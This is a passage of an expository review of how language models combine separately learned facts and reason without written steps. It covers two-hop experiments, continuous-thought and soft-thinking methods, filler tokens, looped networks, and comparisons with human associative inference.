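The mixed-country results seem to conflict with the distributional strategy. If a blend of Spain and France becomes one or the other by the middle of the network, the step that finds the currency or capital should receive only one country. The component swaps support this inference, because they suggest that the weaker country would have little other influence once it had dropped out of the J-space.

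However, the mixture experiment blends a word that the model reads, while the distributional strategy concerns an answer that the model retrieves. A model can clearly represent that a question is about Luna Patel and still assign probability to several possible birthplaces. The experiment doesn't show that uncertainty about a retrieved answer disappears as quickly as uncertainty about a blended word. The carrier sentences also didn't require a second step, so the model didn't need to keep both countries.

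Two subjects can share the J-space at one token, as the citrus fruits and farm animals did, but the model didn't have to choose between them. An experiment with two opposing strategies is a better guide. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that its last choice, A, had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch before choosing again. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only the one that suited the outcome appeared strongly in the J-lens. Swapping the two strategies reversed the choice. The model seems to have selected one strategy before acting on it, although the prompt left little doubt about which was better.

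The lists suggest that several active candidates may together express one vague idea rather than separate guesses. "Whale" and "fish" appeared after "shark" without being hypotheses about anything, and probably expressed the general idea of sea animals. UK, France and Spain might likewise express "somewhere in Western Europe". One could check whether the J-lens also shows Belgium and Portugal for a person whom the model never places in either country. If it does, a single vague idea is the more likely explanation. Such an idea could still influence the second step, for example by favouring the euro, but the network wouldn't be comparing particular birthplaces.

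Competing concepts could also persist at different layers or token positions. The researchers found more unrelated words across all layers than at any one layer, and the mixture experiment covered only a single token. One layer could pass forward a representation of France and another a representation of the UK, and both could affect later layers.

On current evidence, a network probably settles quickly on which word it has read, and may keep several retrieved answers active for longer. People likewise combined categories when catching a shape, but tended to settle on one category after naming the shape. The part of the network's state that it can put into words settles first, which hints at a parallel with people, but the rest settles soon afterwards without the model having named anything.

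Mixed inputs could test the second step directly. The researchers could fill the blank in "The currency of ___ is" with a blend of the UK, France and Spain in which the UK has the largest share, and compare it with a blend of the UK and two countries that don't share a currency. If the network selects a country first, it should answer "pound" both times. If the smaller shares reach the second step together, "euro" should gain more on "pound" in the first blend than either of the other currencies does in the second.

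## Combining facts that were learned separately

After a network has identified a country, it still has to find that country's currency, which it may have learned from a text that never mentioned the person in the question. Familiar examples such as Dallas, Texas and Austin are a poor test of whether a network can combine facts it learned separately, because all three names often occur in the same documents. In a stricter test, researchers teach a model that A leads to B and, separately, that B leads to C. They then ask it to go from A to C without writing B.

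In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran this test with invented people. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is then where Russ's spouse was born. The researchers made up 693 trios of a person, a spouse and a birthplace, and fine-tuned (further trained) four finished models on the facts: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Each question appeared in 30 wordings so that the models would learn the fact and not just a sentence.

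For 450 trios, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, to teach the models the task. For the other 243, the training data included only the two single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

The models learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, all four performed at chance. The researchers also measured the probability that the two open models assigned to the right city. It was about the same as for a city taken at random from another question, so these models weren't close to choosing the right answer.

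### When the facts share a document

But when both facts about a trio appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B answered above chance without writing out intermediate steps. Its accuracy fell when facts about three other couples separated the two sentences. With ten other couples between them, accuracy fell to chance, although the model still gave the right city slightly more probability than a random one. The model also beat chance without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed in with those of ten other trios.

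A network trained on documents that contain both facts may answer correctly without reasoning in two steps. Balesni and colleagues point out that "Russ" comes shortly before "Showing" in these documents, so the network can learn to predict one directly from the other. When the facts are in the prompt, the network can attend to both sentences and doesn't need to retrieve either fact from its weights.

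Balesni and colleagues also tried combining an invented fact with a real one. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked when her favourite language came out or who created it. Over 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing the middle step. It could hardly have scored much above 65%, because it recalled only about that share of the real facts.

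No document could have linked the invented Nadia to Scala's creator, so the model must have combined facts it learned separately. Balesni and colleagues overstate the result slightly when they call it definitive evidence of two-step reasoning in the hidden layers. For some of the questions, fine-tuning may have created a direct link from subject to answer, like those Lin and colleagues found, and we can't tell from a score of 20% whether the model used "Scala" as an intermediate step.

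### An output that doesn't work as an input

The order in which a model stores facts doesn't seem to fully explain why it can know both facts about Russ and Hay but fail to combine them. The model may identify Hay too late, after the layers that store her birthplace, as Biran and colleagues suggested for real facts. But if the two facts were stored at random depths, they would be in the right order about half the time, so this problem alone should leave accuracy at around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training Llama's layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second, and accuracy stayed near chance. That result is harder to interpret because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling the single facts.

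Another possibility is that the model never identifies Hay. The researchers therefore trained layer 10 to encode the spouse's name during two-hop questions. The layer learned to do this only for the trios in the training data, so the intervention didn't help.

Their explanation is that the network retrieves "Hay" from the first fact in a form it can't use to look up the second. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the network to turn "Russ" into a vector that makes it write "Hay". Learning where Hay was born teaches it to start from the vector that the word "Hay" produces when it enters the first layer. Nothing in the training makes these two vectors alike. If the network writes "Hay", the mismatch disappears, because the written word then enters at the first layer.

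Balesni and colleagues only speculated about this, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to it in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. In a small network, they compared the vector for an intermediate answer at layer 5 with the vector for the same entity at layer 1 when it is part of the input. The cosine similarity was −0.003, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated.

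### Practice at being a second step

Zhang and colleagues built on a 2024 experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on artificial facts and kept training it long after it had memorised them. The network eventually answered two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, that it hadn't seen before. This late change from memorising to generalising is called grokking. The network still failed when the questions used facts it had never combined during training.

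The newer study used 40,000 facts about 2,000 artificial entities. The researchers trained the network on every fact individually, and on two-hop questions built from only 95% of the facts. The table shows how an eight-layer network did on new two-hop questions, grouped by which of the two facts came from that 95%. The last column is for a looped network, which runs the same four layers twice.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
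|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improves later in training | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84% |

In the standard network, only the second fact needs to have appeared in two-hop questions during training. When a question needs a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers mostly just convert it into an output. A linear map from layer 5 predicts the final layer's state almost perfectly. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to combine "Hay" with "birthplace" and retrieve the city. Learning a fact only by itself doesn't train them to do this. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on the missing facts as hidden vectors, without any two-hop examples, accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially.

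Looping helps because the layers that look up the first fact can also look up the second. It also forces the network to represent an intermediate answer much as it represents an input, and the similarity between the two representations rises from −0.003 to 0.81. On sentences made from real Wikidata facts, two looped designs correctly answered between 62% and 79% of the questions with an unpractised second fact.

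These results suggest an explanation for why a model can combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one, which surprised Balesni and colleagues. Ordinary text probably often uses the fact about Scala's creator as a second step, in phrases like "the creator of the language we use". The facts about Nadia and Scala would then match the second row of the table. The model had not practised either of the facts about Russ and Hay in a two-hop question, so they match the last row.

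If so, the order of the facts matters. Balesni and colleagues conclude that one of the two facts has to be natural, but in all their mixed questions the invented fact came first. To test the reverse order, one could teach a model an invented fact about Finland, such as its favourite board game, and ask for the favourite board game of the country whose capital is Helsinki. Zhang and colleagues' account predicts that the model would fail, although it has learned that Helsinki is Finland's capital.

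### Teaching a network that Hay is Hay

Lin and colleagues propose a much simpler remedy than looping. They first demonstrated the mismatch in a small GPT-2 network trained on single facts. They ran a query like "Russ's spouse", copied the resulting hidden state, and put it in place of "Hay" in a query like "Hay's birthplace". The network would have given the right city if it had treated the copied state as Hay, but it failed completely.

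They then added training examples they call the identity bridge. In these, the network is given an intermediate answer alone, such as "Hay", and is trained to output the same word. The training data still contained no two-hop questions. In the simplest setting, where each person has only one relation to follow, three modern network designs then answered nearly all the two-hop questions correctly. When the researchers kept only some of the identity examples, accuracy closely matched the proportion they kept.

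It isn't obvious why such a trivial exercise should help. Their one-layer network adds up scores from the input words, as in the Dallas example, and a smaller table of such scores shows the reason. Write the scores that "Russ" gives to "Hay" and "Showing" in the first row of a table, and the scores that "Hay" gives to the same two words in the second:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ y & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

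The two single facts set the entries of 1. The entry $x$ is the direct link from Russ to Showing, which would answer the two-hop question, and $y$ is the link from Hay to itself. Many tables fit the training data, and Lin and colleagues show that training favours those with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when rows share a pattern. For a table with two rows and two columns,

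$$\lVert W \rVert_*^2 = 2 + x^2 + y^2 + 2\,|1 - xy|$$

Without the identity bridge, $y$ can take any value. The norm is 2 whether $x$ and $y are both 0 or both 1, so minimising it does not favour a link from Russ to Showing. The identity bridge sets $y$ to 1. The norm is then $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ if $x = 0$ and 2 if $x = 1$, so the table with the smallest norm includes the link, although no training example mentions Russ and Showing together. Lin and colleagues prove that their full one-layer model with many entities ranks the right answer first on every two-hop question with the bridge, and on none without it.

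The remedy therefore works by creating a shortcut, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. It also becomes less effective as the facts get more complicated. Accuracy fell steadily in every design as they increased the number of relations per person from one to nine. Starting training from smaller weights, or penalising large ones more, recovered much of the lost accuracy. These changes also made the hidden state for "Russ's spouse" more like the one for "Hay", which is closer to real two-step reasoning.

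Lin and colleagues argue that pretrained language models already have something like the identity bridge, since they can repeat a word on request. That may help with real facts, but it can't be enough, because GPT-4o can repeat "Hay" and still couldn't give the birthplace of Russ's spouse.

### Recent models without written steps

Most two-hop questions for large models use real facts, and it is hard to know which of those facts a model has seen together. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared how well models reason over facts they have to remember and facts given in the prompt. They built chains of up to six Wikidata facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and tested large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with written reasoning switched off. For the memory tests, they used only chains for which the model could answer the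 question at each step separately. For the prompt tests, they gave every entity an invented name and added 16 other chains as distractors.

| Where the facts are | Two facts | Six facts |
|---|---|---|
| In memory only | 37–64% | 2–6% |
| In the prompt, with invented names | 100% | 4–29% |

No model got more than 12% of chains of four or more facts right from memory, but Kimi got 81% of four-fact chains right when the facts were in the prompt. On six-fact chains, accuracy was highest, at 36% to 71%, when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so that the models could use both the prompt and their memory.

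The figures for memory may be too high. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links entities that should be connected only through others, but they didn't search the training text, whereas Yang and colleagues did so for their questions. The results also leave out closed models. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered two-hop questions almost perfectly, but the material was familiar.

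Combining facts can be hard for a model even when they are in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues also gave 15 models a list of connections among 50 to 60 randomly labelled nodes. The three main models could name a direct neighbour of a given node 99% to 100% of the time, but a node exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Finding a node two steps away involves more than following a chain, because each node has several neighbours and the model has to exclude any node it could reach in one step.

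The ability also seems to need a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and, for each of three others, which of the first three was born in the same year. It then asked when one of the others was born. None of the models reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Llama 3 8B, which is no larger, beat chance when given Balesni and colleagues' facts in the prompt, so the amount or kind of training probably matters as well as size.

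### Coffee, blanket, cherries

Psychologists call the human version of this task associative inference. Zeithamova and Preston (2010), in *Flexible Memories*, studied how the prefrontal cortex and the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, connect separate experiences in this way. *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm* describes a version in which people see a picture of coffee with a blanket and, in another trial, a blanket with cherries. They make up a story or image for each pair. Later they see the coffee and choose which of three objects is indirectly connected to it, in this case the cherries, because both were paired with the blanket.

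Healthy adults are good at combining facts they learned separately. In *Learning-related representational changes reveal dissociable integration and separation signatures in the hippocampus*, 26 people remembered 95.8% of the first pairs and 97.4% of the second, and made the correct inference 90.4% of the time. If memory for the two pairs were independent, people would know both about 93% of the time (0.958 × 0.974), so joining them seems to add few errors. A fine-tuned model that has to answer immediately loses almost all its accuracy when it has to join the facts.

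The comparison favors people, though, because they have time to think "blanket" before choosing, and in the coffee version the experimenters explain how the pairs overlap before the test. The human result is therefore closer to that of a model that can write out its middle step, and Balesni and colleagues' models did well when they could do this.

### Merged at learning, or joined when asked

The review *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* describes two explanations of how people make the connection. One is that the brain stores the pairs separately and joins them when the question comes up. This resembles a network that finds "Texas" and then "Austin". The other is that seeing the blanket with the cherries reminds the person of the coffee, and the brain stores all three together. That is more like a direct link between the subject and the answer, formed before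 the question is asked.

*Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice* supports the view that the brain joins separately learned facts when it needs the answer. People and mice learned that a sound went with a visual cue and that the visual cue went with an outcome. When they later heard the sound and had to infer the outcome, the hippocampus represented the visual cue that linked the two. The medial prefrontal cortex and midbrain represented the inferred outcome, but the hippocampus showed no sign of it. If learning had already attached the outcome to the sound, one might expect the hippocampus to represent the outcome too.

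There is also evidence for merging. Zeithamova and Preston (2017) found that people integrate overlapping events more when the events occur close together in time. The connection may also form after learning, while the brain is at rest. *Inferior parietal cortex represents relational structures for explicit transitive inference* describes a finding in mice that had learned that X predicts Y and Y predicts Z. During rest, hippocampal cells became active together in brief bursts called sharp-wave ripples, which are often associated with the replay of earlier experience. This joint activity formed a shortcut from X to Z that the mice could use later. The brain probably uses more than one of these methods, and which one may depend on the task.

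Ordinary training gives a network little opportunity to merge facts in the way people do. To combine the fact that Hay was born in Showing with an earlier fact about Russ, the network would have to retrieve the fact about Russ while learning the one about Hay. But models that learn "A is B" often can't go from B back to A, a failure called the reversal curse. The network also doesn't revisit the two facts together later, unless somebody writes a document that contains both.

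Learning two facts in the same setting also matters less for people than learning them from the same document does for a network. In *The effects of episodic context on memory integration*, people made the inference about equally well whether they had learned the two pairs in the same context or in different ones. The comparison is loose, though, because a network trained on Balesni and colleagues' documents still has the first fact in its input when it processes the second, whereas people in these experiments see one pair at a time.

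People can also know both facts and fail to combine them. Among the 26 healthy adults, the lowest individual score was 58.3% on the inference, compared with 83.3% and 91.7% on the two sets of pairs. According to the review, damage to the hippocampus or nearby regions can impair the inference while typically sparing memory for the pairs. The fine-tuned models gave the same pattern of answers, though a damaged brain region and an unsuitable hidden vector are very different causes.

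Combining memories can also cause mistakes. *Reinstatement of item specific contextual details during retrieval* (2021) connects false memories to the recombining of past episodes, the same process that supports the inference. Someone who has linked the coffee to the cherries may later misremember a detail from one scene as belonging to the other.

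## Reasoning that needs more than one pass through the network

The fine-tuned models that couldn't immediately name the birthplace of Russ's spouse did well when they could write "Hay" first. Writing the word gives a model another forward pass through all its layers. How much this helps depends on how much of the reasoning a single pass can do.

If each step of a chain needs at least one layer, a 32-layer network can take at most 32 sequential steps in one pass, however hard the question is. It also needs some layers to read the question and prepare the output. A person can take more steps when a question needs them, because the brain has the loops that Dehaene and Naccache found missing in the model.

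A network can sometimes do more than one step of reasoning per layer. Suppose a prompt contains the links A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E, and asks where the chain from A ends. A network can join neighbouring links at the same time to get A→C and C→E, then join those to get A→E. Each round doubles the length of chain it can follow, so four links take two rounds and eight take three. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that a transformer can determine whether one point in a set of links leads to another if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. Under a widely held assumption about computational complexity, a fixed number of layers isn't enough. Doubling also requires all the links to be in the prompt. When the facts are only in the model's weights, it has no cue to retrieve Hay's birthplace until it has identified Hay.

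### Writing a result down and reading it back

Each token a model writes re-enters at the first layer, so later passes can build on earlier results. If a 32-layer model writes ten tokens before its answer, it makes 11 passes, and a result can go through as many as 352 layers.

The connection between the passes is narrow, though. Attention lets a later token read the hidden states of earlier ones, but each layer can read only states from the same layer. Layer 5 can't read what layer 30 computed one token earlier, so that result can reach it only through the token the model writes.

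*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates how little information a token can convey compared with a hidden state. One token from a vocabulary of about 33,000 can convey about 15 bits. A hidden state of 2,560 16-bit numbers has room for 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as much. These figures are limits on storage, and much of a hidden state may be irrelevant to the next step.

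In the currency example, writing a single country name leaves out the other likely countries. The UK is the most likely country at 0.40, but the euro is the most likely currency at 0.60 because France and Spain both use it. If the model writes "UK", the next step leads to "pound". The earlier hidden states retain traces of France and Spain, but the written text now points to the UK. Similarly, people who have named a category tend to reason from it alone.

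Models often choose the next word at random, in proportion to its probability, instead of always taking the most likely one. In that case, the model writes "France" or "Spain" in 60% of runs and then answers "euro". Each run names only one country, but across many runs the countries appear in proportion to their probabilities.

### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, tried to avoid this commitment with a method they call Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". The model uses the final hidden state from one pass, called a continuous thought, directly as the input to the next, without choosing a word. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that this is meant to let one vector carry several possible next steps at once, since it never has to become a single word.

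The researchers started with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and trained it on problems with written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, later replaced the second step as well, and continued until no written steps remained. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so the continuous thoughts didn't have to reproduce the words they replaced.

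Two of the tests were GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, and ProsQA, which the researchers designed to require search. A ProsQA problem lists relations such as "every dax is a wug" and asks which of two kinds something belongs to. Many of the relations don't lead to the answer.

| Method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Immediate answer, trained without steps | 16.5% | 76.7% |
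| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same gradual training, with identical "pause" tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same gradual training, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Most of the gain on ProsQA came from the gradual training rather than from continuous thought, as the last two rows show. A model that had nothing in place of the written steps did almost as well. On the maths problems, the model with continuous thoughts scored about ten points higher than the one with pause tokens, but lower than the one with written steps.

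To see what the vectors held, Hao and colleagues stopped the model after one or two thoughts and made it continue in words. In one problem, the most likely continuation after the first thought was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After the second, it was "rorpus", with a probability of 0.87. The route to "rorpus" goes through "grimpus", not "lempus", so the first thought had evidently not committed the model to "lempus". The researchers compare this to breadth-first search, which explores all the routes from a starting point together, one step at a time.

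### A search in which one vector holds every option

Zhu, Hao and colleagues worked out how such a search could run in a transformer with only two layers. Give each node of a graph its own direction, $u_v$, at right angles to all the others, and let $V_c$ be the set of nodes that one can reach within $c$ steps. They prove that suitable weights exist for which the $c$-th continuous thought is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

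The thought is the sum of the directions of all reachable nodes, rescaled to length 1. For example, a graph might have the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and G→H, and the question might be whether A leads to F or to H.

| Thoughts so far | Nodes in the vector | Weight of each node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.41 |

After three thoughts, F has a weight of 0.41 and H has 0, so the model answers F. A model that writes its steps might go from A to B to D and get stuck there.

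The first layer copies the start and end of each link onto a marker token. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link whose start it contains and adds the ends of those links to itself. For the first thought, A attends to A→B and A→C, which adds B and C. A feed-forward layer then removes any small weights on other nodes and makes the remaining weights equal.

This takes as many thoughts as the graph's diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between nodes. With written steps, the best known method for a transformer of fixed depth needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Zhu, Hao and colleagues haven't proved that so many written steps are necessary, and they leave that question to future work.

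They also trained a two-layer network from scratch on a version of ProsQA. With continuous thoughts, it was nearly perfect. With written steps, the same network got about 75% right and a 12-layer one got 83%, where guessing would get 50%. At the first step, the network paid far more attention to links from reachable nodes than to other links, with average scores of 2.12 and 0.04. By the fourth step, those scores were 0.29 and 0.12, while links on the correct route scored 2.23. The trained network therefore starts with something like a broad search but increasingly favours one route, instead of weighting all reachable nodes equally as in the proof.

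This search is more like spreading activation than like a person trying one route after another. The final vector shows that F is reachable but not that the route went through C and E, whereas a person who had traced the route could describe it.

### Whether the model uses the other options

A simpler method, called soft thinking, needs no training. Instead of one word, the model takes in an average of the input vectors of its likely next words, weighted by their probabilities:

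$$\tilde{e} = \sum_k p_k e_k$$

With the countries above, this would be 0.40 of the vector for "UK", 0.35 of "France" and 0.25 of "Spain". In the earlier experiment, a blend of Spain and France turned into one or the other by the middle of the network, which is a reason to doubt that all three would survive. Two studies of soft thinking found much the same.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested three 32-billion-parameter models on eight sets of maths, science and programming problems. The models averaged 72.1, 80.1 and 79.2 with soft thinking, compared with 78.5, 82.4 and 83.0 when they wrote ordinary text with randomly chosen words. To find out why soft thinking scored lower, the researchers compared the model's predictions after a blended input with its predictions after each word in the blend alone. The blend usually led to nearly the same prediction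 as its most likely word, and to a very different one from its second most likely word.

Wu and colleagues then set the blend to 60% of one word and 40% of another with a different meaning, and read the layers with the logit lens. Words associated with both became more prominent over the first two or three layers. After that, words associated with the first dominated, and those associated with the second faded. A model that always follows the most likely word in the blend behaves much like one that writes out that word at each step, which would explain the disappointing scores. Adding randomness to the blend improved the scores.

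Soft thinking may also have little to blend. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) measured how evenly QwQ-32B, one of the same models, spread its weight over different words. On average, the spread was about as even as a 96–4 split between two words. When the model was less certain, its weight was usually split between prepositions or punctuation marks rather than important alternatives such as France and Spain. The finding that soft and ordinary tokens lead to almost identical hidden states is therefore weaker evidence than Wu and colleagues' results with 60–40 blends, which had a real second option to lose.

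Coconut models are trained to use continuous thoughts, but Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that removing the thoughts from four fine-tuned models lowered their accuracy on ProsQA by at most one percentage point. The final answer was the most active candidate from the first thought onward. In a model trained to write its steps, the next step was the most active at first, and the final answer became the most active at the end. The Coconut models seem to have found the answer in a single pass and kept it through the later thoughts.

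Small networks trained from scratch gave different results. A two-layer network scored 94.5% with its thoughts and 13.8% without them, and the thoughts appeared to encode several possible next steps. Guessing between two answers should give about 50%, so removing the thoughts probably disrupted more than the search. Widening the vectors helped these networks much more than adding layers did, which fits the proof, since it requires a separate direction for each node.

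A removal test can mislead in the other direction too. *CALR* (2026) reports that a system's accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.01 when researchers removed its hidden reasoning vectors or replaced them with random ones. When they used the vectors from a different problem, accuracy was still 0.42. The system needed reasoning vectors to answer correctly, but they didn't have to come from the problem it was solving.

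Exchanging vectors between problems is therefore the better test. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to use continuous thoughts or written steps, gave it multiple-choice exam questions, and swapped the thoughts or steps between questions.

| Model | Written steps: before and after the exchange | Continuous thoughts: before and after |
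|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 60.9%, 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 39.7%, 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.4%, 71.0% |

On the exam questions, the models clearly relied on their written steps and hardly used their continuous thoughts. But they had learned to use continuous thoughts on logic puzzles, and many exam questions may only require recalling a fact. The result shows that these models didn't reason in their continuous thoughts on these questions, but it doesn't rule out that a model could learn to.

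The good evidence that one fed-back vector can hold several options comes from small networks trained from scratch on graph problems. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining works against this, because it trains the last layers to narrow the options to a single next word. Coconut takes its vector from those layers, after most of that narrowing has happened.

### Repeating the layers, and working over dots

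Looped models, like the small one that could combine two unpractised facts, send a result from the last layer of the loop back to the first without turning it into a word. Four layers that run eight times give the depth of a 32-layer network.

Some looped designs also set the number of rounds as they run. According to *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, the Universal Transformer adds up a stopping probability from each round and halts when the total passes a threshold. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and the threshold is 0.9, it stops after the third round. The Recursive Transformer stops when a further round barely changes the hidden state. The state can settle while the UK leads by only 0.40 to 0.35, so a stable state doesn't imply a confident answer.

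Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, built a small recurrent network that adds as young children often do, by counting up. To add nine to a digit, it puts the digit in a shared workspace, applies an "add one" operation nine times, and sends the result to the output. It answered every problem correctly, and when the researchers left some numbers out of training, it handled those numbers better than a standard transformer in all but one condition. A version that read handwritten digits got 90% right but often kept counting after it had given its answer, which suggests that stopping at the right time is a separate ability from repeating a step, and was harder to learn here.

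The opposite approach gives a model more tokens but no new information. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. Filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open model, from 31% to 61% on chained equations, and from 54% to 72% on questions like "What is 93 plus Mozart's age at death?" On sums of two recalled facts, such as two atomic numbers, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Filler before the question didn't help.

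The dots give the model more positions at which to work, but they don't carry a result back to the first layer, because a dot is the same whatever the model has computed. Using the logit lens, Brauer and colleagues found the first of two atomic numbers at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

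To test whether the answer depends on these hidden numbers, the researchers copied the stored states at 100 dots from one question into another that added the same number to a different fact. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave it as its answer 13% of the time. The continuous thoughts in the exam questions failed this kind of test.

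When the model was given filler while solving chained equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as without filler, but at more positions. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to spread the computation of a single pass over more positions, whereas writing out the steps makes the chain of computation longer.

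### Time for people, tokens for models

MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a 2025 study from Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory, in which Andrea de Varda and colleagues gave seven types of problem to people and to reasoning models (models trained to write out long solutions before answering). They compared people's response times, measured to the millisecond, with the number of tokens in the models' written steps. They counted tokens instead of timing the models because a model's running time depends mainly on the hardware.

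Within each type of problem, the ones that took people longer also took models more tokens. The same pattern held across types. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while puzzles that require inferring how a grid of colours changes took the most of both. Training rewarded the models for correct answers, not for taking as long as people do, so this agreement is not something they were directly trained to show.

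The match doesn't show that people and models take the same steps. Both could put more effort into the same problems but work through them quite differently, because shared difficulty can produce such a match, just as it can for layer depth. De Varda also notes that the models' working often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right.

Russin, Kim and colleagues at Brown University (2025) examine the process more closely in *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks*, testing two possible reasons why separate steps help. Each step may be familiar even when the whole sequence is not, and handling items one at a time may prevent confusion between similar ones.

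In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers on analogies between made-up words. Each word had a hidden position on a five-by-five grid. If B was two squares to the right of A, the answer D had to be two squares to the right of C. The words also belonged to two groups, and fewer than one in a thousand training problems mixed the groups. The networks solved new problems within a group but struggled with mixed ones unless they first wrote down the relation between A and B and then applied it to C. Writing down the relation let them combine two steps that were each already familiar.

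This is the same difficulty as joining the facts about Russ and Hay. The evidence from larger models is less consistent. Five Llama models did better on analogies between related words than between distant ones. Writing out the steps tended to help with the distant ones, but it made one model do worse. People also found distant analogies harder in an earlier study, but Russin and colleagues didn't test whether working step by step helps people.

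For the second reason, they gave people two analogies mixed together, so people first had to work out which words belonged together. In half the problems, the wrong pairs were closer in meaning than the right ones, which made people slower and less accurate. Some participants could press keys to colour the words by possible pairing or, in a second experiment, to see one analogy at a time. These participants used the keys more often on the confusing problems and took longer overall, but weren't more accurate than people without the keys.

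People who looked longer at the right pairing did better, but the longer look may not be the cause, because people who have already spotted the right pairing may choose to keep it on the screen. The better language models also did worse when the wrong pairs were close in meaning, and asking them to write out both pairings before answering lowered their accuracy further. Interference therefore affects both people and models, but the experiments don't show that working step by step solves it for either.

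### Rehearsing, stopping and going back

When people deliberate, they can repeat something to themselves to keep it in mind, stop when they are sure enough, and return to an idea they had dropped. The designs differ in which of these they allow.

| Design | Keeps a result in use | Stops when ready | Goes back to a dropped option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forward pass | Only on the way up | No | No |
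| Filler tokens | At more positions, but no lower in the network | Not when the prompt fixes their number | No sign of it |
| Written steps | Yes, as text | Yes | Yes, in writing |
| Continuous thoughts | Yes, as a vector | Usually a fixed number | In theory, needn't drop any |
| Looped layers | Yes, by repeating the layers | In some designs | Not shown |

Looped layers come closest to rehearsal because they process the same content again and can keep it active or change it. Rehearsal is less necessary when a model writes out its steps, because the word "Hay" stays in the text and the model can use it when generating later tokens. This is more like making notes than repeating a name under one's breath.

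Stopping is easiest when the model writes out its steps, because it can begin its answer at any token. Hao and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when the continuous thoughts should end. On the problems they tested, it worked about as well as always using the same number of thoughts, so they used a fixed number for most experiments.

A model that can go back may not do so. In one of Hao and colleagues' ProsQA problems, the GPT-2 model that wrote out its steps reached a dead end. It could have written another route from Alex, but it made up a link, "every yumpus is a rempus", and carried on.

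## What similar answers and similar activity can prove

Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the same answer to 36 plus 59 as a schoolchild, but it doesn't carry the one. In Marr's terms, the two agree at the computational level (the problem being solved) but not at the algorithmic level (the procedure used). Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) use these terms in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* to describe a basic risk in comparing models with people. Both may solve the same task using different representations, procedures or ways of searching.

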